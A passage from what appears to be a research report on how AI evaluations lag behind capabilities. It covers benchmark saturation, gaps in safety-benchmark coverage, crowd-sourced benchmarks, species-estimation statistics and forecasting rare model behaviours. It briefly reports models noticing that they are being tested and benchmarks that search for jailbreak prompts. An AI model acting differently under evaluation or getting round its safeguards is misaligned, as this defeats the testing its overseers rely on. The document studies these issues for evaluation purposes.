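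Repeated testing works best when the developer still controls the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its model on its own servers could monitor what customers build with it and block risky enhancements, which might allow smaller buffers. If the company publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, the company cannot take the model back when a later test reveals a new danger. Its buffer then has to cover every enhancement anyone might add for as long as people use the model.

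## Studies of when benchmarks appear and how long they stay useful

Testing a model again after release requires someone to write new tasks. Researchers have begun to study when benchmarks appear, how soon they stop being informative, and which risks they cover. This work gives a rough idea of how long a model can have an ability before anyone can measure it.

### From the first sign of an ability to a usable test

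Four things have to happen before a benchmark can track an ability. Someone has to notice, or at least suspect, that a model can do something. They then have to define the ability precisely enough to score it. Next they have to write questions and check the answers. Finally, developers have to adopt the test and run it on new models.

In 2020, demonstrations showed that GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. About a year later, in July 2021, OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced a benchmark called HumanEval, which defined the ability as writing a short Python function that passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI's researchers wrote all 164 problems by hand because their models had trained on so much public code that existing exercises might have been in it. GPT-3 solved none of the problems on its first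 attempt, while Codex, a model with further training on code, solved 28.8%. Judged by its HumanEval score alone, GPT-3 would have seemed unable to program at all, despite the 2020 demonstrations.

A dedicated test of whether models can recognise that they are being tested took longer to appear. In March 2024 an Anthropic employee described a trial in which Claude 3 Opus had to find an out-of-place sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents. The model found it and added that somebody might have put it there as a test. Later that year, a broad set of questions about models' knowledge of their own situation touched on this ability. In 2025 Needham, Edkins and colleagues devoted a study to it, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use.

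In other cases the test came first.

| Ability | Which came first | Test | Best early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | The ability, in 2020 | HumanEval, 2021 | 28.8% (Codex) |
| Recognising a test | The ability, in 2024 | Needham and colleagues' transcripts, 2025 | AUROC of 0.83 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Repairing real software | The test | SWE-bench, 2023 | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| Research-level mathematics | The test | FrontierMath's hardest tier, 2025 | About 5% |

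Nobody appears to have timed the four steps separately. For an ability that nobody expects, noticing it probably takes the longest, because no one is looking for it and it could go unnoticed indefinitely. The other steps start only once somebody has a reason to begin them.

AI companies can adopt new benchmarks quickly. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) list 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official announcements and reports by August 2025. They date 18 of these to 2025, so the companies adopted them within about eight months. However, the list excludes the many benchmarks that the companies never adopted. Gringras and Salahshoor's work on outdated experiments suggests that researchers outside the companies can also be slow to run a test on current models.

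### Why some tests come first

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss their code. To solve a problem, a model has to change the software so that it passes the project's automatic checks. Claude 2 solved 45 problems, or 1.96%.

The low score was close to ideal for a new benchmark. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) relay advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators. He recommends tasks that people already do, so that a system that solves them would make someone more productive. He also thinks leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% at the start, and considers a benchmark obsolete at release if the best model already scores 80%.

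Advice like this works when people already do the task. Programmers had been fixing software for decades, companies wanted machines to help, and GitHub held thousands of bugs with their accepted fixes. There was no similar archive for recognising when one is being tested, which nobody does as a job.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because programmers could also have written HumanEval years before GPT-3. They had little reason to, since no general language model seemed close to passing it. By 2023 researchers knew that models could write short functions, and repairing a whole project was an obvious next step. The two kinds of test therefore differ mainly in whether somebody wanted, feared or expected the ability before models had it. SWE-bench could come early partly because models' unexpected success with short functions had suggested what to test next.

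### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when leading models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. Evaluators can then write harder questions of the same kind, because they already know which ability they want to measure. They can't do this for an ability in the coverage gap, which has no test to build on.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They drew mainly on 61 reports that major developers had released between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps in the sample. For each one, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

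R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE estimates how much the difference between two scores could vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap between the top five models, and close to 0 when the gap is clear. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. They treated a test of n questions as though it had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth scores 86%. Treating the benchmark as 20 questions gives an error of about 10 percentage points and a high index of 0.86, while using all 400 reduces the error to 2.3 points and the index to 0.05. When the researchers recalculated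 their own data using the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five bands. Their ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the top five models all scored 5%, the index would be very high, although the models would have mastered almost nothing. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

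Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among those less than two years old, 42.9% had a high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers considered many properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The number of questions was a predictor partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower index. The researchers found no benefit from keeping questions private, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

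Deveci and Ataman used a simpler measure, asking whether any model from the three companies had scored at least 80%. The following counts come from the figures in their paper.

| Year of the benchmark | Benchmarks | Still below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 15 |

They write that models had passed the threshold on nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but these counts give 24 out of 34. Their prediction that many of the rest would fall within one or two years has held up better. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set of problems in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

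Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark measures an ability well, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered that ability. But Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models do well on it. Forecasters then lose the series of results they need for their trend lines, and the companies have to find or build a replacement.

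### What replacement costs

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic account of why replacements are scarce. In their model, a question's power to separate leading AI systems is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how familiar developers or their models already are with the question. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. Evaluators cannot use a question to compare systems if all of them get it right or all of them get it wrong. As c rises, easy questions stop being useful and someone has to write harder ones.

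Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people have both the expertise to write a very hard question and the knowledge of AI to judge what will be hard for a model. They also argue that private organisations will invest too little in benchmarks. If a better benchmark were worth $10 million to regulators, customers and researchers, but its producer could capture only a tenth of that value, it would have no commercial reason to spend more than $1 million.

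Their evidence on cost comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Among more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial specialists, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that difficult evaluation work is expensive, but it doesn't show how the cost of a benchmark question rises with difficulty, because the tasks included other kinds of work and the data come from a single company.

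The model also represents the ability of leading systems by one number, c, so it explains why evaluators keep having to replace old questions with harder ones, but not how they would find a new kind of ability. The argument about investment probably applies even more strongly to the search for new kinds of ability. A company can sell a harder programming test to people who already care about programming, but it would struggle to sell a search that might find nothing.

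In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. On 23 February 2026 the company published a new audit and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 problems the auditors examined, all of which models often failed to solve, at least 59.4% (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

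Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. Some models were already scoring around 80%, so faulty checks may account for much of their remaining errors. Akhtar and colleagues cite the case as evidence that mistakes in a test can make scores level off even when models could do better.

SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired benchmark, and it needed another thorough check within two years. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. Such repairs require good programmers and mathematicians, who meanwhile can't write tests of abilities that no benchmark covers. The repairs are still worth making, since many people rely on these scores. But they will tend to come before new tests, because users complain about faulty benchmarks and nobody complains that an unnoticed ability has no test.

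### Which risks safety benchmarks cover

The most direct evidence on what benchmark designers look for comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, an audit of 210 AI safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). They searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers that mentioned benchmarks together with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in further batches, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

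They then sorted the benchmarks by two questions: whether people are aware of the risk in question, and whether they understand it from evidence.

| Category | Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented, and already monitored | Fixed prompts that tend to produce toxic text | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected, but not fully understood | Searches for new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
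| Unknown knowns | Understood in other fields, but overlooked in AI safety testing | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Unforeseen | Harmful behaviour that arises when several agents interact | 2 |

An audit of benchmarks found that 81% tested for documented risks and 1% looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Of the benchmarks audited, 186 used a fixed set of data and 143 tested only a single exchange with the model. Only 72 included a clear statement of which risks they left out.

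Before sorting the benchmarks, two of the researchers practised on ten of them and compared their labels. The whole team then divided up the work, and a second person checked each label. Yu and colleagues still describe the exact counts as indicative, and there are good reasons to be cautious about them.

A benchmark can hardly test for the last category, unknown unknowns, because a behaviour described well enough to test for is no longer one. It can only search in a way that might reveal one. One of the two benchmarks in this category used a language model to write the test questions, and the auditors recorded that it relies on fixed data. Building it may have revealed something unexpected, but running the same questions on a new model only checks for behaviour that has already been named. The other, LLMArena, assesses models' abilities in environments with several agents, and its title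 doesn't mention safety.

Many of the 33 benchmarks aimed at known unknowns search for new examples of a familiar risk. GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, for example, look for new prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, which is a known kind of failure. The boundary between known unknowns and known knowns is also unclear. The auditors put HarmBench in the first category and JailbreakBench in the second, though both test how well models resist such prompts.

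Some of the 210 hardly belong in the sample. One is a paper about security flaws in JavaScript packages, and another about translating C programs into Rust. A third, on children's rights and large datasets, is one of the five unknown knowns.

None of these objections would reverse the main finding. If all 33 known unknowns are really new examples of documented risks, the share of benchmarks that test for documented risks rises from 81% to 97%. Even if every benchmark without a fixed dataset might discover something unforeseen, that would be at most 24 of the 210, or about 11%. Someone could still notice a surprise while reading a model's answers to fixed questions, but this is less likely because most of the benchmarks reduce answers to a pass or a fail.

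However, the audit covers published benchmarks, and most open-ended exploration doesn't produce one. Developers employ people to probe their models freely, and users report odd behaviour. The 1% is therefore a poor estimate of the total effort that goes into looking for unforeseen risks. It is better evidence about the published tests researchers use to compare models.

Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark list the risks it leaves out, which they rate as a low-effort change. Evaluators could then compare the lists to find familiar risks that no benchmark covers. Designers can list only the risks they have thought of, so for other risks Yu and colleagues recommend open-ended methods, such as letting models write test questions and observing groups of agents.

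## Very large benchmarks written by many contributors

If no single team can list everything models can do, hundreds of people could each propose a task. Their proposals might serve as a sample of all possible tasks, as a thousand polled voters do for a whole country. The quality of the sample depends on who volunteers and which tasks the organisers accept.

### How BIG-bench collected its tasks

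The best-known attempt is the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), which appeared in 2022. It had 204 tasks and 450 authors from 132 institutions, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of the contributors. The tasks covered many subjects, including linguistics, mathematics, biology, physics, childhood development, social bias and software. The organisers gave them to human experts and to models with between a few million and hundreds of billions of parameters. Larger models did better, but all the models did poorly compared with the experts.

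The organisers wanted to find abilities that existing benchmarks would miss. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises their complaints about those benchmarks. Models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE within 18 months of its release. Most benchmarks also tested narrow abilities, often ones that models were already known to have, so they could not reveal anything unexpected.

BIG-bench let anybody submit a task. Reviewers judged each task against ten criteria, including whether contributors had explained why the ability was important to measure. Small tasks were welcome, such as one on logical arguments with only 32 questions, so a specialist could write all the questions by hand.

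This produced some tasks that a committee of AI experts would probably never have listed. In one, the model must identify a film from a string of emoji. In another, it must match Swahili proverbs with English ones. A third consists of questions in Spanish about cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures.

### Which tasks improved steadily

BIG-bench's organisers used two measures to describe how scores on a task change as models grow. Suppose the models are in order of size and their scores are y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. Each step is the difference between one score and the next. Let R be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

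linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

A single large step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median. Here are two invented tasks, each with scores for six models.

| Task | Scores, from smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Sudden | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 | 2.4 | 50 |

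*Artificial Scientific Discovery* reports that performance tended to improve gradually on tasks relying on knowledge or memorisation, and to jump on tasks with several steps or with scoring rules that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* says that performance improved smoothly on most tasks.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted the 210 tasks in their version of BIG-bench by hand. By their labels, 58 tasks (28%) improved smoothly, 67 stayed near chance until some model did much better, and no model beat chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because scores had no clear relation to model size. The researchers admit that "near chance" is a matter of judgement.

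They also found no clear pattern in which subjects produced jumps. Tasks on analogies and social reasoning jumped unusually often, while arithmetic, the classic example of a sudden ability, jumped relatively rarely. Model size did not reliably predict abilities either. On 14 tasks, including the emoji films, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM showed an ability that GPT-3 and LaMDA lacked, even though the largest versions of those two models had more than twice as many parameters and took more computing power to train.

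Some of the jumps may have been due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition and counting hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, then tested them on longer problems than those in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could solve the longer problems and one that mostly failed. The probability of success rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump. The two groups remained visible under a continuous measure of error instead of accuracy. BIG-bench's curves generally relied on one model at each size, so a task's label may partly reflect chance.

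### Keeping only the questions that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), also used many contributors, but more specialised ones. Scale AI, which helped create it, says nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Every question needed a clear answer that was easy to check but hard to find quickly online. The organisers then discarded questions that leading models could already answer.

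At the exam's launch in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%. Fortune (2025) reported that a month later OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers and combines information, reached 26.6%. The exam's creators thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score in mid-February 2026 was still 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. By September 2026 the best score on the text-only questions was 61.4%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because 14% of the full exam's questions require understanding an image.

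The low scores at the start were partly a result of the filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and a model always answers 700 correctly, never answers 200 correctly, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It would score about 75%. If the organisers try each question once and keep those the model gets wrong, about 250 remain: the 200 it never gets right and about 50 it missed by chance. The model would then score about 10% on the remaining questions, because it would get about half of those 50 right on a second try.

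This filter suits an exam meant to track progress for several years, but it removes the questions that would be most useful for finding unnoticed abilities. If a plant pathologist submits a question about a rare fungus and every model answers it correctly, the organisers reject it, even though those answers may be the first sign that models can diagnose plant diseases. Evaluators could learn more about the coverage gap from a published list of rejected questions, with the models' answers, than from the exam itself.

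BIG-bench's contributors aimed for problems beyond the models of the time, but a task could be included even if models could already do it. Its successors selected more strictly for difficulty. BIG-bench Hard kept tasks that models failed when answering directly but did better on when reasoning step by step. In 2025 Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaced each task in BIG-bench Hard with a harder one that tests the same kind of reasoning.

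In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores on the rest of BIG-bench from its scores on a few tasks. The 24 BIG-bench Hard tasks they used gave no better predictions than 16 randomly chosen tasks. Nobody had designed BIG-bench Hard for this purpose, but the result suggests that tasks selected for difficulty are less representative, and so a poor guide to what else a model can do.

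### How a large sample can miss a whole category

Suppose that a proportion q of all proposals falls into some category of ability, and that contributors choose their tasks independently. The chance that n tasks include none from that category is

(1 − q)^n

If one proposal in 100 concerns a given category, BIG-bench's 204 tasks have a 13% chance of missing it, and 1,000 tasks would almost certainly include it. But if only one proposal in 10,000 concerns it, even 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of missing it. If the rules exclude the category, extra contributors make no difference.

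The proportion q in the formula depends on what contributors find interesting, so BIG-bench is a sample of what people propose rather than of what models can do. Contributors also do not choose independently, since most of them were researchers who read similar papers and knew the same earlier models. The 210 tasks that Wei and colleagues list include four about proverbs, three about metaphors and five versions of simple arithmetic, but none is named after hacking. Ye and colleagues warn that the tasks come from the research community and may not match what people use language models for.

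Contributors also favour tasks that are easy to score. Esposito and Zhang note that benchmark designers typically choose questions that are clearly answerable and easy to check, rather than sampling at random from all possible questions. Humanity's Last Exam required such questions, so nobody could submit a week of laboratory work or a difficult negotiation. Its creators acknowledge that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research independently, as a University of Sydney article (2026) points out.

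BIG-bench's rule about justification probably had a similar effect. Contributors could easily justify testing an ability that people already considered important, but would have found it harder to justify a test based only on a hunch that models might be good at something odd. The emoji task shows, however, that reviewers were not very strict.

What contributors know about earlier models also influences the tasks they write. Wei and colleagues found that many of the kinds of task on which no model beat chance involved long texts, computer code, repeated interaction or several steps, all of which they describe as weaknesses of language models. People who know about a weakness write tasks to test it. This is a good way to track progress on known problems, but it directs effort towards weaknesses that somebody has already noticed.

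### Today's abilities in the 2022 collection

One rough test of the contributors' foresight is to look for tasks among the 210 that relate to abilities people discuss today. The matches below are based on the tasks' names and subjects, and several are loose.

| Ability discussed today | Closest task in BIG-bench | Result in 2022, from Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Python programming challenge | No model beat chance |
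| Finding faults in programs | Automatic debugging | Jumped with PaLM |
| Mathematical proof | Mathematical induction | No model beat chance |
| Playing chess | Finding checkmate in one move | No model beat chance |
| Persuading people | A task called "convinceme" | Evaluation incomplete |
| Inferring facts about a writer | Deciding whether texts share an author | No model beat chance |
| Recognising a test | Self-awareness | No model beat chance |
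| Doing long jobs on a computer | A text navigation game | No model beat chance |
| Breaking into computer systems | None | – |
| Locating photographs | None | – |

The contributors anticipated more than one might expect. They proposed tasks related to programming, proof, chess and persuasion when models were bad at them or nobody had finished testing them. People had already thought of these abilities by 2022, even if how much models later improved at them came as a surprise.

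However, a related task falls far short of an adequate test. Navigating a text game is far easier than operating a computer for hours, and comparing two texts is different from working out where a stranger lives. The models in BIG-bench also worked with text and had no tools, so contributors had little reason to propose tasks such as attacking a network or searching a photograph. Contributors who write tasks for one generation of models will tend to miss abilities that depend on the next generation's new inputs and tools.

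### What an incomplete sample can reveal

An incomplete sample of tasks can still be useful, because if a model unexpectedly does well on one odd task, evaluators can look more closely at related ones. A model that suddenly identifies films from emoji, for example, may have become better at combining vague clues, so evaluators could test it on other puzzles, coded messages or incomplete medical notes.

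Predictions can help identify such surprises. Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 51 models in six families, and trained a network to predict missing results. When they hid results at random, the network explained about 95% of the variation in scores. It even did well on a task that earlier researchers had noted for its sudden jump in scores, probably because its training data included the same jump under similar conditions.

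The network did much worse on larger models. When the researchers hid every result for the largest version of PaLM, the network explained only 15% of the variation. Adding a tenth of that model's results to the training data raised the figure to 68%. So running a small, varied set of tasks on a new model can reveal a lot about how it will perform on the rest of the collection, as one would expect if a few general factors influence many scores. The tasks on which the network's predictions are still badly wrong would be good places to look for new abilities.

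Evaluators would first have to repeat the test, because a score of 50% on 32 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and in a collection of 200 tasks a few will seem to jump by chance. They would also need to check individual tasks, because one surprising score barely changes the average of 204.

Tasks that earlier models failed are also worth retesting. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks on which no model beat chance were the best candidates for future jumps. Their 45 tasks, which included finding checkmate in one move, could serve as a watch list. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct surprised people with its chess about a year after the list appeared, and anyone who had tried the checkmate task on it might well have noticed the change.

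They also describe a failure that was as misleading as Slatton's first chess tests. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM later beat chance without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

Following up on surprising results works best for finding abilities close to the tasks people have already written. Success on an emoji task might lead an evaluator to try other puzzles, but it gives little reason to test whether the model can break into a computer.

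## Statistical estimates of what testing has not yet seen

How often similar tasks recur in a collection gives some idea of how much the collection is missing. If hardly any two tasks are alike, the contributors have probably missed many other kinds. They may have found nearly all the kinds they were likely to propose if every kind has turned up several times. Biologists face the same question when they survey a forest, and statisticians have developed formulas that estimate how many species a survey has missed without identifying them.

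### Corbet's butterflies

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. Back in England, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Fisher found an answer, and in 1956 Good and Toulmin improved on it, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species*. The improved method alternately adds and subtracts the entries in Corbet's table:

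118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 + 20 − 19 + 20 − 15 + 12 − 14 + 6 − 12 + 6 = 75

So Corbet could expect about 75 new species. In general, let Φ₁ be the number of species seen once, Φ₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and let t be the length of the new survey divided by the length of the old one. Then

number of new species ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

To see why the signs alternate, suppose that Corbet catches a certain species λ times in two years on average, at random moments. The probability that he misses it on the first trip and catches it on an equally long second one is

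e^−λ × (1 − e^−λ) = e^−λ × λ − e^−λ × λ²/2! + e^−λ × λ³/3! − …

The terms on the right are the probabilities of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice and exactly three times on a single trip. Adding them up over all species gives the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, and so on. Corbet's table gives estimates of these numbers, so Corbet does not need to know how many species exist or how common each one is.

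Good and Alan Turing had already found a simpler formula for a single further observation. If n is the number of observations so far, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ Φ₁/n

If 1,000 observations include 50 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about 5%. If we shuffle the observations, the last one is new only if its kind appears nowhere else, which is true of 50 out of 1,000. Lee and Böhme (2024) note in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

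Any single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are. Under this guarantee, with 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth after 1,000 observations and 1.6 points after 100,000.

Many kinds can also remain unseen when the chance of seeing a new one is small. If a thousand unseen kinds each appear once in a billion observations, the chance that the next observation reveals any of them is only one in a million. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that statisticians who estimate the total number of kinds have to assume a minimum probability for the rarest one.

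### How far ahead the estimates reach

The Good-Toulmin formula works well if the new survey is no longer than the old one. For longer surveys, t is greater than 1 and its powers grow quickly. If Corbet had planned to return for four years, t would have been 2, and the formula would have predicted 8,388 new species from his full table but −188,220 if the last column were left out.

Statisticians can stabilize the formula by giving less weight to species that appear many times in the survey. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such smoothed estimates are reliable for values of t up to roughly the logarithm of n. They also proved that no method that works for every possible mixture of common and rare species can be reliable for much larger t. The logarithm grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand observations to about 14 for a million.

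To look further ahead, one has to assume something about the species nobody has seen. A common choice is a power law, in which ever rarer species continue in the same pattern as the known ones. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends a simple version. If S is the number of species seen so far, then

number of new species ≈ S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where α = Φ₁/S

Suppose a survey has found 1,000 species, 300 of them only once. Under the power law, a survey 100 times as long should find about 3,000 more. If 400 of the 1,000 had appeared only once, the prediction would be about 5,300 more. Small differences in the data can greatly change predictions this far beyond it, and the data cannot show whether the power law holds for species that nobody has observed.

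### How many theorems a model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models with a method called KnowSum. The researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They discarded any names they could not find on Wikipedia or either of two mathematical reference sites, and counted names that led to the same web page as one theorem. They then counted how many theorems had appeared once, twice and so on, and used a smoothed formula to predict how many new ones would appear in 100 times as many answers.

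These are some of the results when they counted only names that contain the word "theorem".

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely in its answers. The researchers conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. That is a loose summary, since seven of the nine models expressed more than 50% on theorems and all nine expressed 15% or less on a test of biomedical questions.

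The estimated totals depend on extrapolating very far. The researchers requested 600,000 theorems from each model, and the logarithm of 600,000 is about 13, so extrapolating by a factor of 100 is well outside the range where prediction is reliable for every distribution. They tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest.

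They chose the factor of 100 partly because the estimates stopped rising at around 80. However, their formula uses only the first few counts, and its estimates must level off whatever the data. With eight counts, its weights approach 8 for theorems seen once, −28 for those seen twice, 56 for those seen three times, and so on. The levelling off is therefore not evidence that a model has run out of theorems.

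Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably kept listing the same famous theorems, which would explain why it appeared to know only a sixth as many as Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. KnowSum estimates what a model would eventually produce in response to one prompt, and a model that never lists an obscure theorem may still be able to state it when asked for it by name. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. They limit their claims to knowledge that one can count and check, and acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it.

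### Random tests of software

Software engineers have used species estimates in a setting where they can run far more tests. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to a program to try to make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each route an input can take through a program's code as a species. He ran a fuzzer for a week on software that reads JPEG images.

After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 routes, 447 of which had appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 routes had appeared just once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Because no input had crashed the program, the later estimate was also an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next input would cause a crash.

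Böhme also estimated the total number of routes, using a formula from ecology:

total ≈ S + Φ₁²/(2Φ₂)

At 12 hours, 70 routes had appeared twice, which gave an estimated total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total was 5,408. The early estimate was about 18% too high, but it correctly indicated that the search was well advanced and still worth continuing.

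One of Böhme's forecasts was far too low. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. He extrapolated that it would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. This fuzzer concentrates on inputs similar to those that have reached new parts of the program, so a single discovery can change what it tries next. Böhme also warns that his estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate.

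### Deciding when to stop testing an AI system

AI developers can treat kinds of failure as species. They might give an agent tasks drawn at random from past user requests, record each failure, and estimate how likely the next task is to produce a new kind of failure. But they will want to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit is valid for only one check, and someone who checks often enough will eventually see a low figure by chance.

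*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. Suppose someone claims that this chance is still at least u, and a gambler with $1 bets against the claim. In a simple version of the game, each test multiplies her money by 1 + u if it reveals no new kind of failure, and by u if it does. If the claim is true, she cannot expect to make money, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If she reaches $20, the developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

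For u = 0.001, she needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. A single new failure would lose her nearly all her money, so the full method divides the money among many bets with different stakes and starting times. On records of real coding agents, this method gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing limit that is valid only if the results are checked once.

A limit of one in 1,000 may still be too high for a popular product. If users gave the agent ten million tasks a day, up to 10,000 of them could end in a kind of failure that testing had not revealed. Seeing a kind of failure only once is also a weak test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times.

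### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer who knows which behaviour to worry about can forecast further ahead. A model that refuses a request may comply if someone sends the same request often enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. Most requests have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest p.

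To forecast those largest values, the researchers convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in a small test. According to extreme-value theory (the statistics of record highs and lows), the highest scores will follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. For example, if the top request in a hundred has a p of one in a million and the top request in a thousand has a p of one in 10,000, then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the top request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the top request in 100,000 about once in 60.

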